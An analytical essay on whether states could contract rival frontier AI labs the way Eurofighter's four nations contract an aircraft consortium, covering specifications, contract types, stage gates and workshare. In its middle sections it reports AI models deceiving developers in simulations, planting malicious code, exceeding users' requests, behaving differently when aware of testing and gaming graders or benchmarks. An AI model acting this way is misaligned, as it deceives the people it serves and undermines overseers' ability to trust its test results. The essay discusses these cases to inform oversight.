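# Contracting rival frontier AI labs on the model of an aircraft consortium: what carries over and what does not

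## How aircraft consortia are contracted, and the proposals to contract AI labs

In a multinational aircraft programme, several states order a military aircraft together, and firms from those states design and build it together. The states set up a joint agency as the customer, the firms set up a joint company as the supplier, and the two sign contracts with each other. Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom bought the Tornado combat aircraft this way. They later joined with Spain to buy the Eurofighter Typhoon, Europe's largest joint military aircraft programme.

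Some recent proposals for an international AI project would have states hire private companies in a similar way. These companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability and compete hard with one another. Aircraft makers also compete, yet several have worked on one fighter under joint contracts for decades. Whether rival labs could do the same depends on what each part of the aircraft arrangement does and on what made it work.

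### The Eurofighter chain

In 1985 the four governments agreed to develop the Typhoon, which first flew in 1994 and entered service in 2003. According to the British National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), they worked together mainly to reduce what each nation would pay to design, produce and support a very complex aircraft. They also wanted closer military cooperation and stronger aerospace industries at home. The industrial aim explains much of the consortium's structure, since a government that cared only about price could have bought a finished fighter from abroad.

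*Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (Matthews and Al-Saadi, 2021) describes five levels in the aircraft's supply chain, from the ministries down to the makers of single components.

| Level | In the Eurofighter programme | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer states | Defence ministries of Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK | Decide what to buy and provide the money |
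| Programme agency | NETMA | Acts for the four states as one customer |
| Consortium companies | Eurofighter GmbH (aircraft), Eurojet Turbo GmbH (engine) | Sign the contracts and coordinate the whole product |
| Partner firms | Aircraft: Airbus in Germany and Spain, BAE Systems, Leonardo. Engine: MTU, Avio, ITP, Rolls-Royce | Own the consortium companies, design and build the main parts |
| Suppliers | More than 400 European companies across the network | Provide equipment and components |

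A programme agency is the body through which several states act as one customer. One example is the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA), which replaced separate agencies for the two aircraft in 1996. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025) puts NETMA's running costs for 2024 at €54 million, most of it for staff. That was only about 0.9% of all spending on its programmes, which implies a total of about €6 billion for the year. The agency manages engineering, logistics, contracts and payments, and it investigates the prices that industry quotes. Its auditors also visit the firms to inspect programme-owned assets and review milestones that the firms have certified themselves.

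NETMA has much less authority than its position in the chart suggests. According to the National Audit Office, it manages the contracts, but the nations keep decisions such as whether to go ahead with an upgrade, and all four must agree. Matthews and Al-Saadi count the lack of delegated authority among the agency's major weaknesses. Each nation also has its own maintenance contracts outside NETMA, and the UK placed one with BAE Systems for its aircraft and another with Rolls-Royce for its engines. Industry therefore has one counterparty for the joint work, but the four governments behind it can still disagree.

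The partner firms own a consortium company, which signs the contract with the agency. For the Eurofighter, this is Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH, founded in 1986 and based in Hallbergmoos near Munich, the same town as NETMA. Airbus holds 46% of it, BAE Systems 33% and Leonardo 21%. The company had only 416 employees in 2020, because most of the engineers and all the factories stay with the owners. It coordinates design, production and upgrades, and is the customer's single point of contact. If a wing from Italy does not fit a fuselage from Germany, the agency can take the problem to the company without first working out which firm is at fault.

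Eurojet does the same for the engine, which comes from a different set of firms. Both companies sign the principal development contracts with NETMA, so the engine and airframe must meet the same design and performance requirements.

Eurofighter announced that NETMA and the consortium company, Eurofighter GmbH, had agreed on a €3.9 billion support contract, with options for another €0.9 billion, to keep the four nations' Typhoons available from August 2021 to the end of December 2026. Airforce Technology's *Eurofighter and NETMA sign two contracts to strengthen Eurofighter Typhoon fleet* describes two other support contracts, which NETMA signed on behalf of the nations and Eurofighter GmbH signed on behalf of BAE Systems and its partners.

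Each partner firm owns part of the consortium company and does part of the work. BAE Systems makes the forward fuselage, Airbus makes the centre fuselage in Germany and the right wing in Spain, and Leonardo makes the left wing. Each of the four countries also has its own final assembly line. A country's workshare is the fraction of the work that goes to its industry. Under the rule of juste retour ("fair return"), a country's workshare matches its share of the orders or the cost.

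The same rule applies to suppliers. Airbus in Spain, for example, is responsible for designing the Typhoon's communications system, and the German firm Rohde & Schwarz leads on the radio within it. Rohde & Schwarz defines what the radio must do and passes the requirements to Leonardo, Indra in Spain and LFK in Germany. The finished radio then goes to the assembly lines. Firms buy through open competition, regardless of nationality, only for fittings, raw materials and simple parts.

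The arrangement is slow, and the National Audit Office named it among the causes of the programme's cost growth. It has also produced aircraft in quantity: Matthews and Al-Saadi put deliveries at 572 by May 2021. Nine of its mechanisms could in principle go into a contract with AI labs:

- One customer agency, through which several states place joint orders.
- One consortium company, which signs for all the partner firms and coordinates their work.
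- A specification, the written list of what the product must do before the customer accepts it.
- Workshare, which promises each country's industry a fraction of the work.
- Negotiated prices, which customer and supplier work out from the supplier's costs where no rival bid exists.
- Rules on knowledge, which settle what the partner firms must show one another and who may use the results.
- State consent to exports, which lets governments restrict sales to other countries.
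- Inspection in the plant, where the agency's auditors check assets and milestones at the firms themselves.
- Decision by consensus, which gives every partner state a veto.

### Three proposals and their precedents

Writers on international AI projects have most often used the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as precedents. Three proposals from 2024 to 2026 instead use precedents in which companies played a central part. None takes the Eurofighter as its main model, and they differ on whether the leading labs should be contractors at all.

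*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the proposal closest to an aircraft contract. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and presents it as work in progress. It outlines a treaty organisation for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries essential to the supply of advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

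This organisation would contract one or more companies to develop the AI, and MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. It would pay for training runs (the computations that produce a model from data) perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it would own the resulting models. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights. Weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and a copy of them is enough to run the model.

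Under the treaty, members would also agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, and the draft text requires the organisation's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. MacAskill wants at least a short monopoly on AGI so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments and protect the weights more easily. Unlike the proposed organisation, NETMA, which buys the Eurofighter from BAE Systems and its partners, has no say over what else its contractors build. A treaty body with control over all frontier training would have far more leverage over its contractors than any aircraft agency has, but only if the states that host the labs were willing to enforce the ban.

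MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that Western states founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar had argued for this model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They reason that AGI will probably serve commercial purposes more than military or scientific ones, so a jointly owned commercial system is a better guide than a bomb project or a physics laboratory. Intelsat was also quick to set up. Its members signed the first agreements two years after an American law committed the country to a global system, and its satellites covered every continent by 1969. The United States could have built the system alone but chose to share it, mainly for the influence that sharing would bring.

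In Intelsat's early years, a private American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites. Companies in member countries could expect contracts in proportion to their countries' investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive, which is a much weaker promise than juste retour. Members also had free access to all inventions and technical data, a term frontier labs would find hard to accept.

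The draft treaty covers the hiring of labs in little more than one sentence, which provides that the organisation contracts one or more companies. It makes the choice of lab a major decision and gives the organisation ownership of the results. It has no counterpart to Eurofighter GmbH and does not set out how several labs would work together, which is where the experience of aircraft consortia is most useful.

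In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, rejects CERN as a model for a joint AI project in favour of the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that developed the F-35. CERN and the International Space Station serve science, have no significant military use and have included geopolitical adversaries. Frontier AI matters far more for national security, and the danger of theft is high, so Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. In the Joint Strike Fighter programme, Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor, with subcontractors from the partner countries. Partner states fall into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, how far their firms may bid for work and when they get the aircraft.

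Belfield's version for AI is a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. The US government would probably make the main decisions, and allies and companies would have the right to raise concerns and to leave. The partners would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a large computing cluster and train one pilot model on it. They would put in more money only if the pilot went well.

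Belfield also gives the fullest argument for working through companies. They have most of the expertise. Nationalising them at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them for less would bring long legal battles. Private investors are already willing to spend tens of billions, which a state project would have to replace. He concludes that the government needs willing partners, and that companies will be willing only if they can still profit from frontier AI. The argument applies equally to MacAskill's treaty body, which would own the models and so take away much of what the companies hope to profit from.

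Belfield concedes that the Joint Strike Fighter is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and he rates an allied partnership as less feasible than either a private or a purely national project. Unlike the Eurofighter, the Joint Strike Fighter has one leading government and one lead contractor, so it needs neither unanimity among the states nor a company that the firms own together. However, somebody must pick the leader. Applied to AI, one lab would take the place of Lockheed Martin and its competitors would become subcontractors, and it is hard to see why a lab near the frontier would accept the lesser role.

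*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new developer that would compete with the leading labs. Countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Spain and the UK would combine their existing efforts into a "Public AI Company". Its members might include public institutes, such as Japan's RIKEN, and private firms, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Together they would train the basic models, share computing power and sell under one brand, while each national member would adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres. The company would begin with existing open models, because Tan, Jackson and colleagues do not think a $2 billion frontier model is the right first product.

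The choice of Airbus follows from this aim. In the late 1960s Europe's airliner makers were each too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. Governments supplied finance and purchase commitments, the firms specialised in different parts of the aircraft, and together they broke into the market. Tan and his co-authors see the same weakness in AI developers outside the United States and China. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. Tan and his co-authors attribute Airbus's success to meeting a market demand, and warn that the new company's managers must be free to respond to customers rather than seek political favour.

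Airbus is thus evidence that weaker firms can join forces against a leader, but poor evidence that states can bind the leading firms to a joint contract, since those firms need one another less. MacAskill uses the name for a different purpose. His "Airbus for AGI" is a rival programme that American allies could threaten to build if Washington refused to share control.

### How to test the comparison

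A precedent shows that an arrangement worked once, under the conditions of its time. To judge whether part of it would work again, we need to identify the problem that part solved and the condition that allowed it to do so, then check whether that condition holds in the new case. If it does not, something else may still solve the same problem. A difference between a fighter and an AI model matters only for mechanisms that relied on the feature that differs. For example, the fact that an AI model has no wings matters for a mechanism that assigned the left wing to Italy and the right wing to Spain, but not for mechanisms that did not depend on wings.

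The Forethought report on Intelsat tests its own analogy roughly as follows. In satellites, the United States had a commanding technical lead and needed its allies only for radio frequencies and ground stations. In AI, it depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make the most advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. This dependence gives Washington a stronger reason to share a project, which supports the model's joint ownership. But the Intelsat talks went so fast partly because the Europeans had little to bargain with, so the same dependence makes a speedy agreement less likely.

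Critics of the aircraft comparison usually raise four differences. The first to come up in drafting a contract is that a fighter is a specified product, while frontier AI is open-ended research. Governments can state the speed, range and weapons they want in a fighter, but, as Belfield observes, people often learn what an AI model can do only after it is trained or even released. This difference is real but easy to overstate, because the Typhoon's requirements also changed. The four governments conceived it mainly for air-to-air combat against Soviet forces. In 2004, a year after it entered service, the UK decided to spend £119 million on a ground-attack capability for its early aircraft, and did not get it until 2008.

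Aircraft consortia and frontier labs also sell to different customers. The four partner states accounted for 511 of the 662 Typhoons on order in May 2021, and other governments accounted for the rest. Frontier labs sell to businesses and the general public, so a programme agency would be one customer among many. Aircraft firms do not depend wholly on governments either, and Matthews and Al-Saadi report that Rolls-Royce divides its work about equally between civil and military products. But Rolls-Royce does not put the Typhoon's engine on airliners. A lab could sell nearly the same model to the agency and to everyone else, which would weaken the agency's bargaining position on price and priority.

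Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people or states not meant to have it, is slower with aircraft than with AI models. A country that obtains a Typhoon still lacks the factories, parts and trained engineers to make another. Someone who copies a model's weights has a working model and needs only enough computers to run it. Export licences can stop a shipment of aircraft at the border, but they give little protection against the copying of weights.

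The last objection is that the labs compete with one another outside the project, but the aircraft firms do too. By 2021 Germany and Spain had joined France in one project for a successor to the Typhoon, while the UK and Italy were working with Sweden on another, so companies that still built the Typhoon together were designing rival replacements for it. Rivalry alone does not rule out a joint contract, but the problem is more direct for the labs, because they could use what they learned from one another in the joint project in their competing products.

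An invented example shows how these differences would affect a contract. Four states set up a programme agency, which pays three rival frontier labs, A, B and C, $60 billion over three years to develop advanced AI together, while each lab keeps selling its own models to other customers.

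## Defining what the labs are paid to deliver

The four states in the invented example have to put in writing what their $60 billion buys. In an aircraft contract, the specification does this by listing the requirements. The consortium company uses the list to work out its price, and the agency uses it to draw up the acceptance test that a delivered product must pass before the customer pays for it. The list also settles most arguments about failure. If an aircraft misses a written requirement, the supplier normally has to fix it at its own expense, but the customer has to pay extra for anything not on the list.

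Gaps in a contract's wording can leave the buyer unprotected. A 2009 contract for repairing Typhoon equipment guaranteed repair times of 30 to 120 days for 65 critical items, but only for certain kinds of failure. According to the National Audit Office, nearly half of the items the UK sent in did not meet the guarantee's conditions. Industry repaired only 71% of the others on time. The contract for spare parts had no penalty for late delivery, and the Royal Air Force had to strip parts from other aircraft when spares for the Falkland Islands did not arrive. The UK did better with its own contract with BAE Systems, which requires the company to keep a set number of aircraft available, something both sides can count. The company largely met its targets.

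The quality of the specification also limits the choice of contract. In a fixed-price contract, the parties agree the price in advance and the supplier bears any cost overrun. The vaguer the specification, the riskier this is for the supplier, and a prudent supplier accepts these terms only if it knows roughly what the work involves. In a cost-plus contract, the customer pays the supplier's allowed costs and a fee, so the customer bears the overrun.

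### What nobody knows before a training run

A lab chooses the data, the amount of computation and the training method, and then tests the model to find out what it can do. In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, then an upcoming model, and announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the top level of OpenAI's risk scale. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and strengthened its security while testing continued. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger in the risk framework it first wrote in 2023, but it could not tell which model would reach the critical level until it had one to test.

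Faults are harder to specify than capabilities, because a model can pass one test for a fault and fail another. When OpenAI launched the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did so in 0% of cases, against 48% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from its own simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and planted malicious code in open-source projects. It made such unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, although it also attacked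 targets it had described as real. If a contract had defined safe behaviour by OpenAI's test alone, the agency would have had to accept this model.

Progress is partly predictable. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of AI reasoning, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that current models can automate work in any field where the model already has enough knowledge and a computer can check exactly whether an answer is right. Programming largely meets both conditions. An agency could therefore order better programming or better mathematical proofs with some confidence. Much of what governments would want from advanced AI, such as sound policy advice or reliable obedience to instructions, has no exact check, so it is much harder to specify in a contract.

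### A target that lasted six months

If the agency had wanted a demanding test for its contract in March 2026, ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation had just launched, would have been an obvious choice. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player has to work out each game's rules and goal without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. People could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1%.

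| 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup | Score on a setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models | Under 1% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported for the same games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores from an ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* also listed models from Google and Anthropic at 99% and 98%.

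A contract to pay $60 billion for a score of 50% within three years would have looked ambitious in March. In September a model passed that mark on either setup, and OpenAI was due to offer it to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers within days. The agency would have owed $60 billion for a capability available through a monthly subscription. Fighter specifications also become outdated, but the customer can rarely buy a better aircraft on the open market six months after signing.

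Another dispute would be over which column of scores counts. With a pass mark of 85%, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would both have failed on the standard setup and passed on the adapted one. OpenAI had raised this problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that testers should use these settings because its customers do. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a common setup without any supplier's special settings keeps comparisons fair, but ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of result.

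Each side has a good argument, and an agency would need both kinds of test. It needs a common setup to compare labs A, B and C, and the supplier's own setup to find out what it will get in use. The contract therefore has to specify the setup and the version of the test as well as the score. Aircraft engineers similarly state the load and altitude at which a fighter must achieve a certain range. They know from long experience which conditions matter, whereas OpenAI and ARC Prize were still arguing about them four months after the launch.

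Labs can also train for a known test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. When the foundation examined Google's Gemini 3, the model used the tests' own number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although neither the code nor the test's name was in the prompt. The foundation concludes that the secret part of a test must differ clearly from any published examples. This makes it hard for an agency to decide how much of an acceptance test to reveal, because suppliers want to see the test in advance so that they can build to it. Revealing the test does little harm with a fighter, since an aircraft that flies the required distance in the test can also do so in service, but an AI model may do well on a published test and poorly on the work the test stands for.

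With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had wrongly expected that AI would still need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve.

### A finished model that failed

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Ray (2026) quotes the company's verdict in the title *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Observers had still expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar,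 2026). A specification that listed only capabilities would probably have obliged the agency to accept the model.

OpenAI bore this loss because no customer had ordered the model. Under a joint contract, who bears such a loss would depend on the type of contract. Suppose lab B spends $4 billion (an invented figure) on a model that then fails its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

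Under a fixed-price contract worth $5 billion, the agency pays nothing until the model passes. If lab B has spent $4 billion on a model that fails, and can repair it for another $0.5 billion, the lab still makes a profit of $0.5 billion. If it can't repair the model, it loses everything it spent. Under a cost-plus contract with an 8% fee, the agency pays $4.32 billion for the failed model, or $4.86 billion if the repair succeeds.

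If lab B failed the acceptance test, it would usually lose less than the full cost of training, because it could reuse the base model, the general model that exists before further training shapes its behaviour. OpenAI, for example, intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra. Under a fixed price, the agency would pay lab B nothing for a failed model, but the lab could still use the base model in its next commercial product, so it would carry less risk than the contract suggests. Under cost-plus terms, the agency would have paid for the base model, and it should secure the right to use it before the work begins.

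A fixed price also gives the lab a strong reason to get a doubtful model through the test. In the example, lab B would gain $5 billion from a pass. Jackson points out that labs already face commercial pressure to release such models, since some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI withheld the model anyway, so a lab can resist this pressure. But OpenAI had set the standard and judged the result itself, and a public customer that pays billions for a pass cannot leave that judgment to the supplier.

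Cost-plus terms remove most of the reward for hiding a fault, but they give the lab little reason to save money and require the agency to check the lab's accounts. For frontier training runs, this is probably a smaller problem than hidden faults, because an agency can audit spending more easily than it can detect deception in a model. A fixed price still suits anything both sides can count, such as hours of computing time or a guaranteed volume of use.

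Safety findings also delay delivery. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in 2026 after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and held back some larger runs for longer. A contract with penalties for late delivery would have fined the company for this caution. The agency should exempt safety pauses from these penalties and accept that labs may sometimes use the exemption to excuse ordinary delays.

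### The objection that fighters are badly specified too

A sceptic could say that this contrast flatters the aircraft industry. The Typhoon had a specification, yet its development cost the UK £6.7 billion, up from the £3.2 billion the government approved in 1987. Production stayed within its approved £13.5 billion, but only because the UK cut its order from 232 aircraft to 160. Development and production together rose from an approved £16.7 billion to a forecast £20.2 billion by 2010, and the cost per aircraft rose 75%, from about £72 million to about £126 million. The first aircraft arrived four and a half years late.

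Giving the air-defence fighter a ground-attack role also took years. In 2010 the UK was spending £445 million on a ground-attack upgrade for its second batch of aircraft. The partners had contracted for the upgrade and expected the first deliveries in 2012, but had not yet fully defined what its first phase would do.

The National Audit Office's breakdown of the costs weakens the objection. Changes to the aircraft's equipment, weapons and sensors accounted for only £332 million, or about a tenth, of the £3.5 billion increase in development and production costs. Most of the rest came from the way the partners worked together, the difficulty of the technology and delays. That tenth understates the cost of changing needs, since it leaves out the £445 million upgrade and later ones that the ministry thought might cost up to £2.6 billion. Even so, the original estimates were poor mainly because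 officials had been too optimistic. The auditors' consultants compared the Typhoon with the cost trend of earlier aircraft and found its production cost normal for its type, so officials could have used earlier fighters to make a more careful estimate in 1996.

Fighters and frontier models differ only in degree in cost and in changing requirements. Both are new technology, and buyers of both tend to promise too much. The difference in acceptance is almost one of kind. When the UK wanted its early Typhoons to attack ground targets, it knew what they lacked. It could ask industry for laser-guided bombs and a pod to aim them, agree on a price and check the result. The Typhoon did not gain abilities like these by accident during development. A more capable AI model may have abilities that nobody ordered and faults that nobody thought to test for, and the customer learns of them only after most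 of the money has been spent.

An AI specification needs upper limits as well as minimum requirements. It should name capabilities, such as autonomously attacking well-defended computer systems, that require the lab to stop and consult the agency even if the model has met every target. It also needs a procedure for adding tests during the contract. The Typhoon partners took a step in this direction when they began defining upgrades in smaller increments, in a rolling programme, so that industry could understand each requirement and respond faster.

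### Paying for something other than a finished model

If the agency cannot describe the model it wants, it can pay for something it can describe, most simply the labs' effort. The agency pays for computing time, staff and electricity, and the labs commit to using them on an agreed line of research. Inspectors can verify how many chips a training run used and for how many days, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a lab gave the project its best ideas or kept them for its own products. Payment for effort is a cost-plus arrangement, so the states also bear the whole loss if the research fails.

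Buying access shifts the risk to the labs. The agency pays to use a model only after testing it, and the labs bear the cost of failed models, which they recover from all their customers. A government that had planned to buy access to GPT-6.1 Astra would have lost only some time, since it could have gone on using GPT-6 Astra. Access contracts should be short because prices fall fast. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. An agency that had agreed in September to pay GPT-6 Astra's price for three years would have been overpaying by November.

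However, an agency that buys access gets the same product as every other customer. It has no say in what the labs build next or how carefully they build it, so buying access is the wrong arrangement if the states wanted a joint project in order to gain that influence.

Prizes also leave the risk with the developers, and they let outsiders compete. ARC Prize has for years offered a prize to any team that scores 85% on its reasoning tests. Nobody claimed it in 2024 or 2025, so the organisers paid nothing for the main goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the mark on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in December 2026, and that the best reached 91.25%. The four teams shared a bonus of $150,000. The winning solutions are all open source and can run offline.

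The prize had little effect on the frontier labs. ARC Prize's results page shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, six months before the prize teams reached that level. A lab that sells access to a secret model has no interest in publishing it for a share of $150,000. A prize of several billion dollars would attract more attention, but A, B and C would each have to pay for a training run with no guaranteed return, and the sponsor would still need a test that remains valid. Prizes fit narrow goals that a computer can verify, such as a proof of a stated theorem or a working defence against a known type of cyberattack.

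### Short stages

The remaining substitute is to divide the programme into stages. At a stage gate, the customer reviews the results so far and decides whether to fund the next stage. At the start, the customer needs to describe only what would justify continuing, not the final product.

Aircraft agencies can sign short contracts. In the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), Italy, Japan and the UK are developing a fighter that will replace the Typhoon in British and Italian service from 2035. The GCAP Agency is the customer, and the supplier is Edgewing, a company that BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese firm own in equal parts. The programme's first joint contract, worth £686 million, was for design and engineering work. The agency awarded it on 1 April 2026, and it ran only until 30 June, according to Defaiya's *Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) Agency Awards First Contract to Edgewing*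 (2026).

GCAP's three-month contract was short for budgetary reasons, although it looks like a strict stage gate. Großwald's *GCAP Signs First Tri-National Contract* links its length to a delay in the UK's defence investment plan, and Janes describes it as a bridge to the first full contract, worth £4.6 billion over 18 months. Großwald's *GCAP Agency Awards Edgewing a GBP 4.6 Billion Development Contract* reports that the full contract began on 1 July, the day after the bridge ended, and covers detailed design and a flying demonstrator. Average spending is about £229 million a month under the first contract and £256 million under the second, so the work continued at nearly the same pace. GCAP is therefore good evidence that three states and a jointly owned company can commit for three months at a time, but it provides no evidence that they would stop if the results were bad.

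A gate works only if the customer is willing to stop the programme. Aircraft programmes are hard to stop because they support so many jobs. The Typhoon supports about 8,600 in the UK alone. An AI project would employ fewer people, but the fear of falling behind a rival state could make it just as hard to stop. OpenAI offers a more encouraging precedent. It requires its models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use them, and it did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. An agency could place its gates at points where a lab already stops to test.

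In the invented contract, the agency divides the $60 billion into stages of $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion, with a gate after each of the first two. Suppose that the project has a 60% chance of passing each gate. The agency always pays for the first stage. It pays for the second with a probability of 0.6 and for the third with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Its expected outlay, in billions of dollars, is

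10 + (0.6 × 20) + (0.36 × 30) = 10 + 12 + 10.8 = 32.8.

The agency would therefore spend $32.8 billion on average, a little over half of the full budget. Actual spending could be much lower or higher, with a 40% chance of stopping after $10 billion, a 24% chance of stopping after $30 billion, and a 36% chance of spending all $60 billion.

The saving assumes that the early stages reveal something about the later ones, which is uncertain if new capabilities and faults appear only in the largest training runs. It also assumes that the labs accept that the agency may leave. They would have to hire staff and reserve chips for a third stage that has only a 36% chance of going ahead, so they would probably ask for a cancellation fee or a higher price in the early stages. Either would reduce the $27.2 billion that the gates appear to save.

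The gates must also stop the projects that should end. Suppose only 60% of projects deserve to pass each gate, but the tests are so easy that 90% do. Expected spending rises to 10 + 18 + 24.3 = $52.3 billion, and most of the extra money goes to work the agency should have ended.

An agency could notice a badly written gate before the money ran out. The clearest sign would be that a model already on sale passes the test on the day the stage begins, as would have happened by September with a target based on ARC-AGI-3. Other signs are a result that changes with the test setup, and a fault that never appears in one lab's test but appears often in an independent one. If all three labs pass every gate comfortably, the agency should suspect that they have trained for the test.

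The most telling sign would be a model that scores well but disappoints the people who use it. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misreads what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. Most of the user feedback he collected was negative. The model scored four times as high as the previous best on one alignment measure, yet he considers it badly aligned. This is one commentator's judgement, but an agency could make the same check more systematically. Before each gate, its staff could use the model on real work for several weeks, and the agency could also run secret tests written after the previous stage. If the staff's experience clearly conflicted with the test results, the agency would have reason to rewrite the gate before paying for the next stage.

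## Dividing the work among the labs

An agency that knows what each stage should achieve must still decide who does each part. In European aircraft programmes, governments make many of these decisions themselves because they want work for their own industries as well as the aircraft.

### How the partners divided the Typhoon

The four states planned to buy 620 Typhoons, and each received a share of the work close to its share of the orders. The order shares in this table are calculated from the aircraft numbers that Matthews and Al-Saadi report.

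| Country | Planned orders | Share of planned orders | Workshare | Orders by May 2021 | Share of those orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 232 | 37.4% | 37.5% | 160 | 31.3% |
| Germany | 180 | 29.0% | 30% | 181 | 35.4% |
| Italy | 121 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 96 | 18.8% |
| Spain | 87 | 14.0% | 13% | 74 | 14.5% |

The UK cut its order by almost a third and kept its 37.5% of the work. A state therefore benefits from fixed shares if it places a large order at the start and cuts it later. Recalculating shares is also disruptive, because firms have to hand over work to one another. On the Tornado, the British share rose from 42.5% to 47.7% after Germany cut its order by 98 aircraft. The Typhoon partners also recalculated once, according to the National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), which puts the UK's share at 33% during development and 37.4%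 during production. The percentages in the table therefore probably apply to the production phase, although Matthews and Al-Saadi date them to 1985.

Some sections of the aircraft are split between companies in different countries. BAE Systems and Leonardo each make a section of the rear fuselage. Airbus in Spain builds the right wing but makes the slats on the front edges of both wings, and BAE Systems and Leonardo split the moving surfaces on the back edges.

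The most valuable work is the design of whole systems, such as communications or flight control. Matthews and Al-Saadi count 42 of these design responsibilities and assign 21 to BAE Systems, 10 to Leonardo, seven to Airbus in Germany and three to Airbus in Spain. All the partners share the remaining one, weapons, but by convention they credit it to BAE Systems, which leads on most of the weapons. That gives BAE Systems 22 of the 42, or 52%, well above the UK's workshare. Juste retour fixes how much work each country gets, but the partners bargain over which work. BAE Systems won the Typhoon's avionics, for example, partly because it had led on the Tornado's.

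NETMA keeps an account of the parts that cross borders. It periodically compares each country's work with its agreed share and settles any difference in cash or extra work.

### What the division cost

Britain's General Electric Company, an electronics firm unrelated to its American namesake, bid alone to develop the Typhoon's flight-control system. Its bid met the technical requirements and was far cheaper than the alternative, but the workshare rules excluded it and a consortium got the job. The workshare percentages also forced Marconi, a British electronics firm, to subcontract work to partner countries. When a component failed Marconi's tests, Marconi had to send it back to its foreign maker for repair before testing could resume.

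With four assembly lines, each line also gains less experience of building the aircraft. Matthews and Al-Saadi cite an estimate that each doubling of Typhoon output cut the labour per aircraft by about 15%. If 620 aircraft were split equally among four lines, with no learning shared between them, each line would build 155, two doublings short of 620. The last aircraft on each line would then take 1/0.85² = 1.38 times as much labour as the 620th aircraft on a single line.

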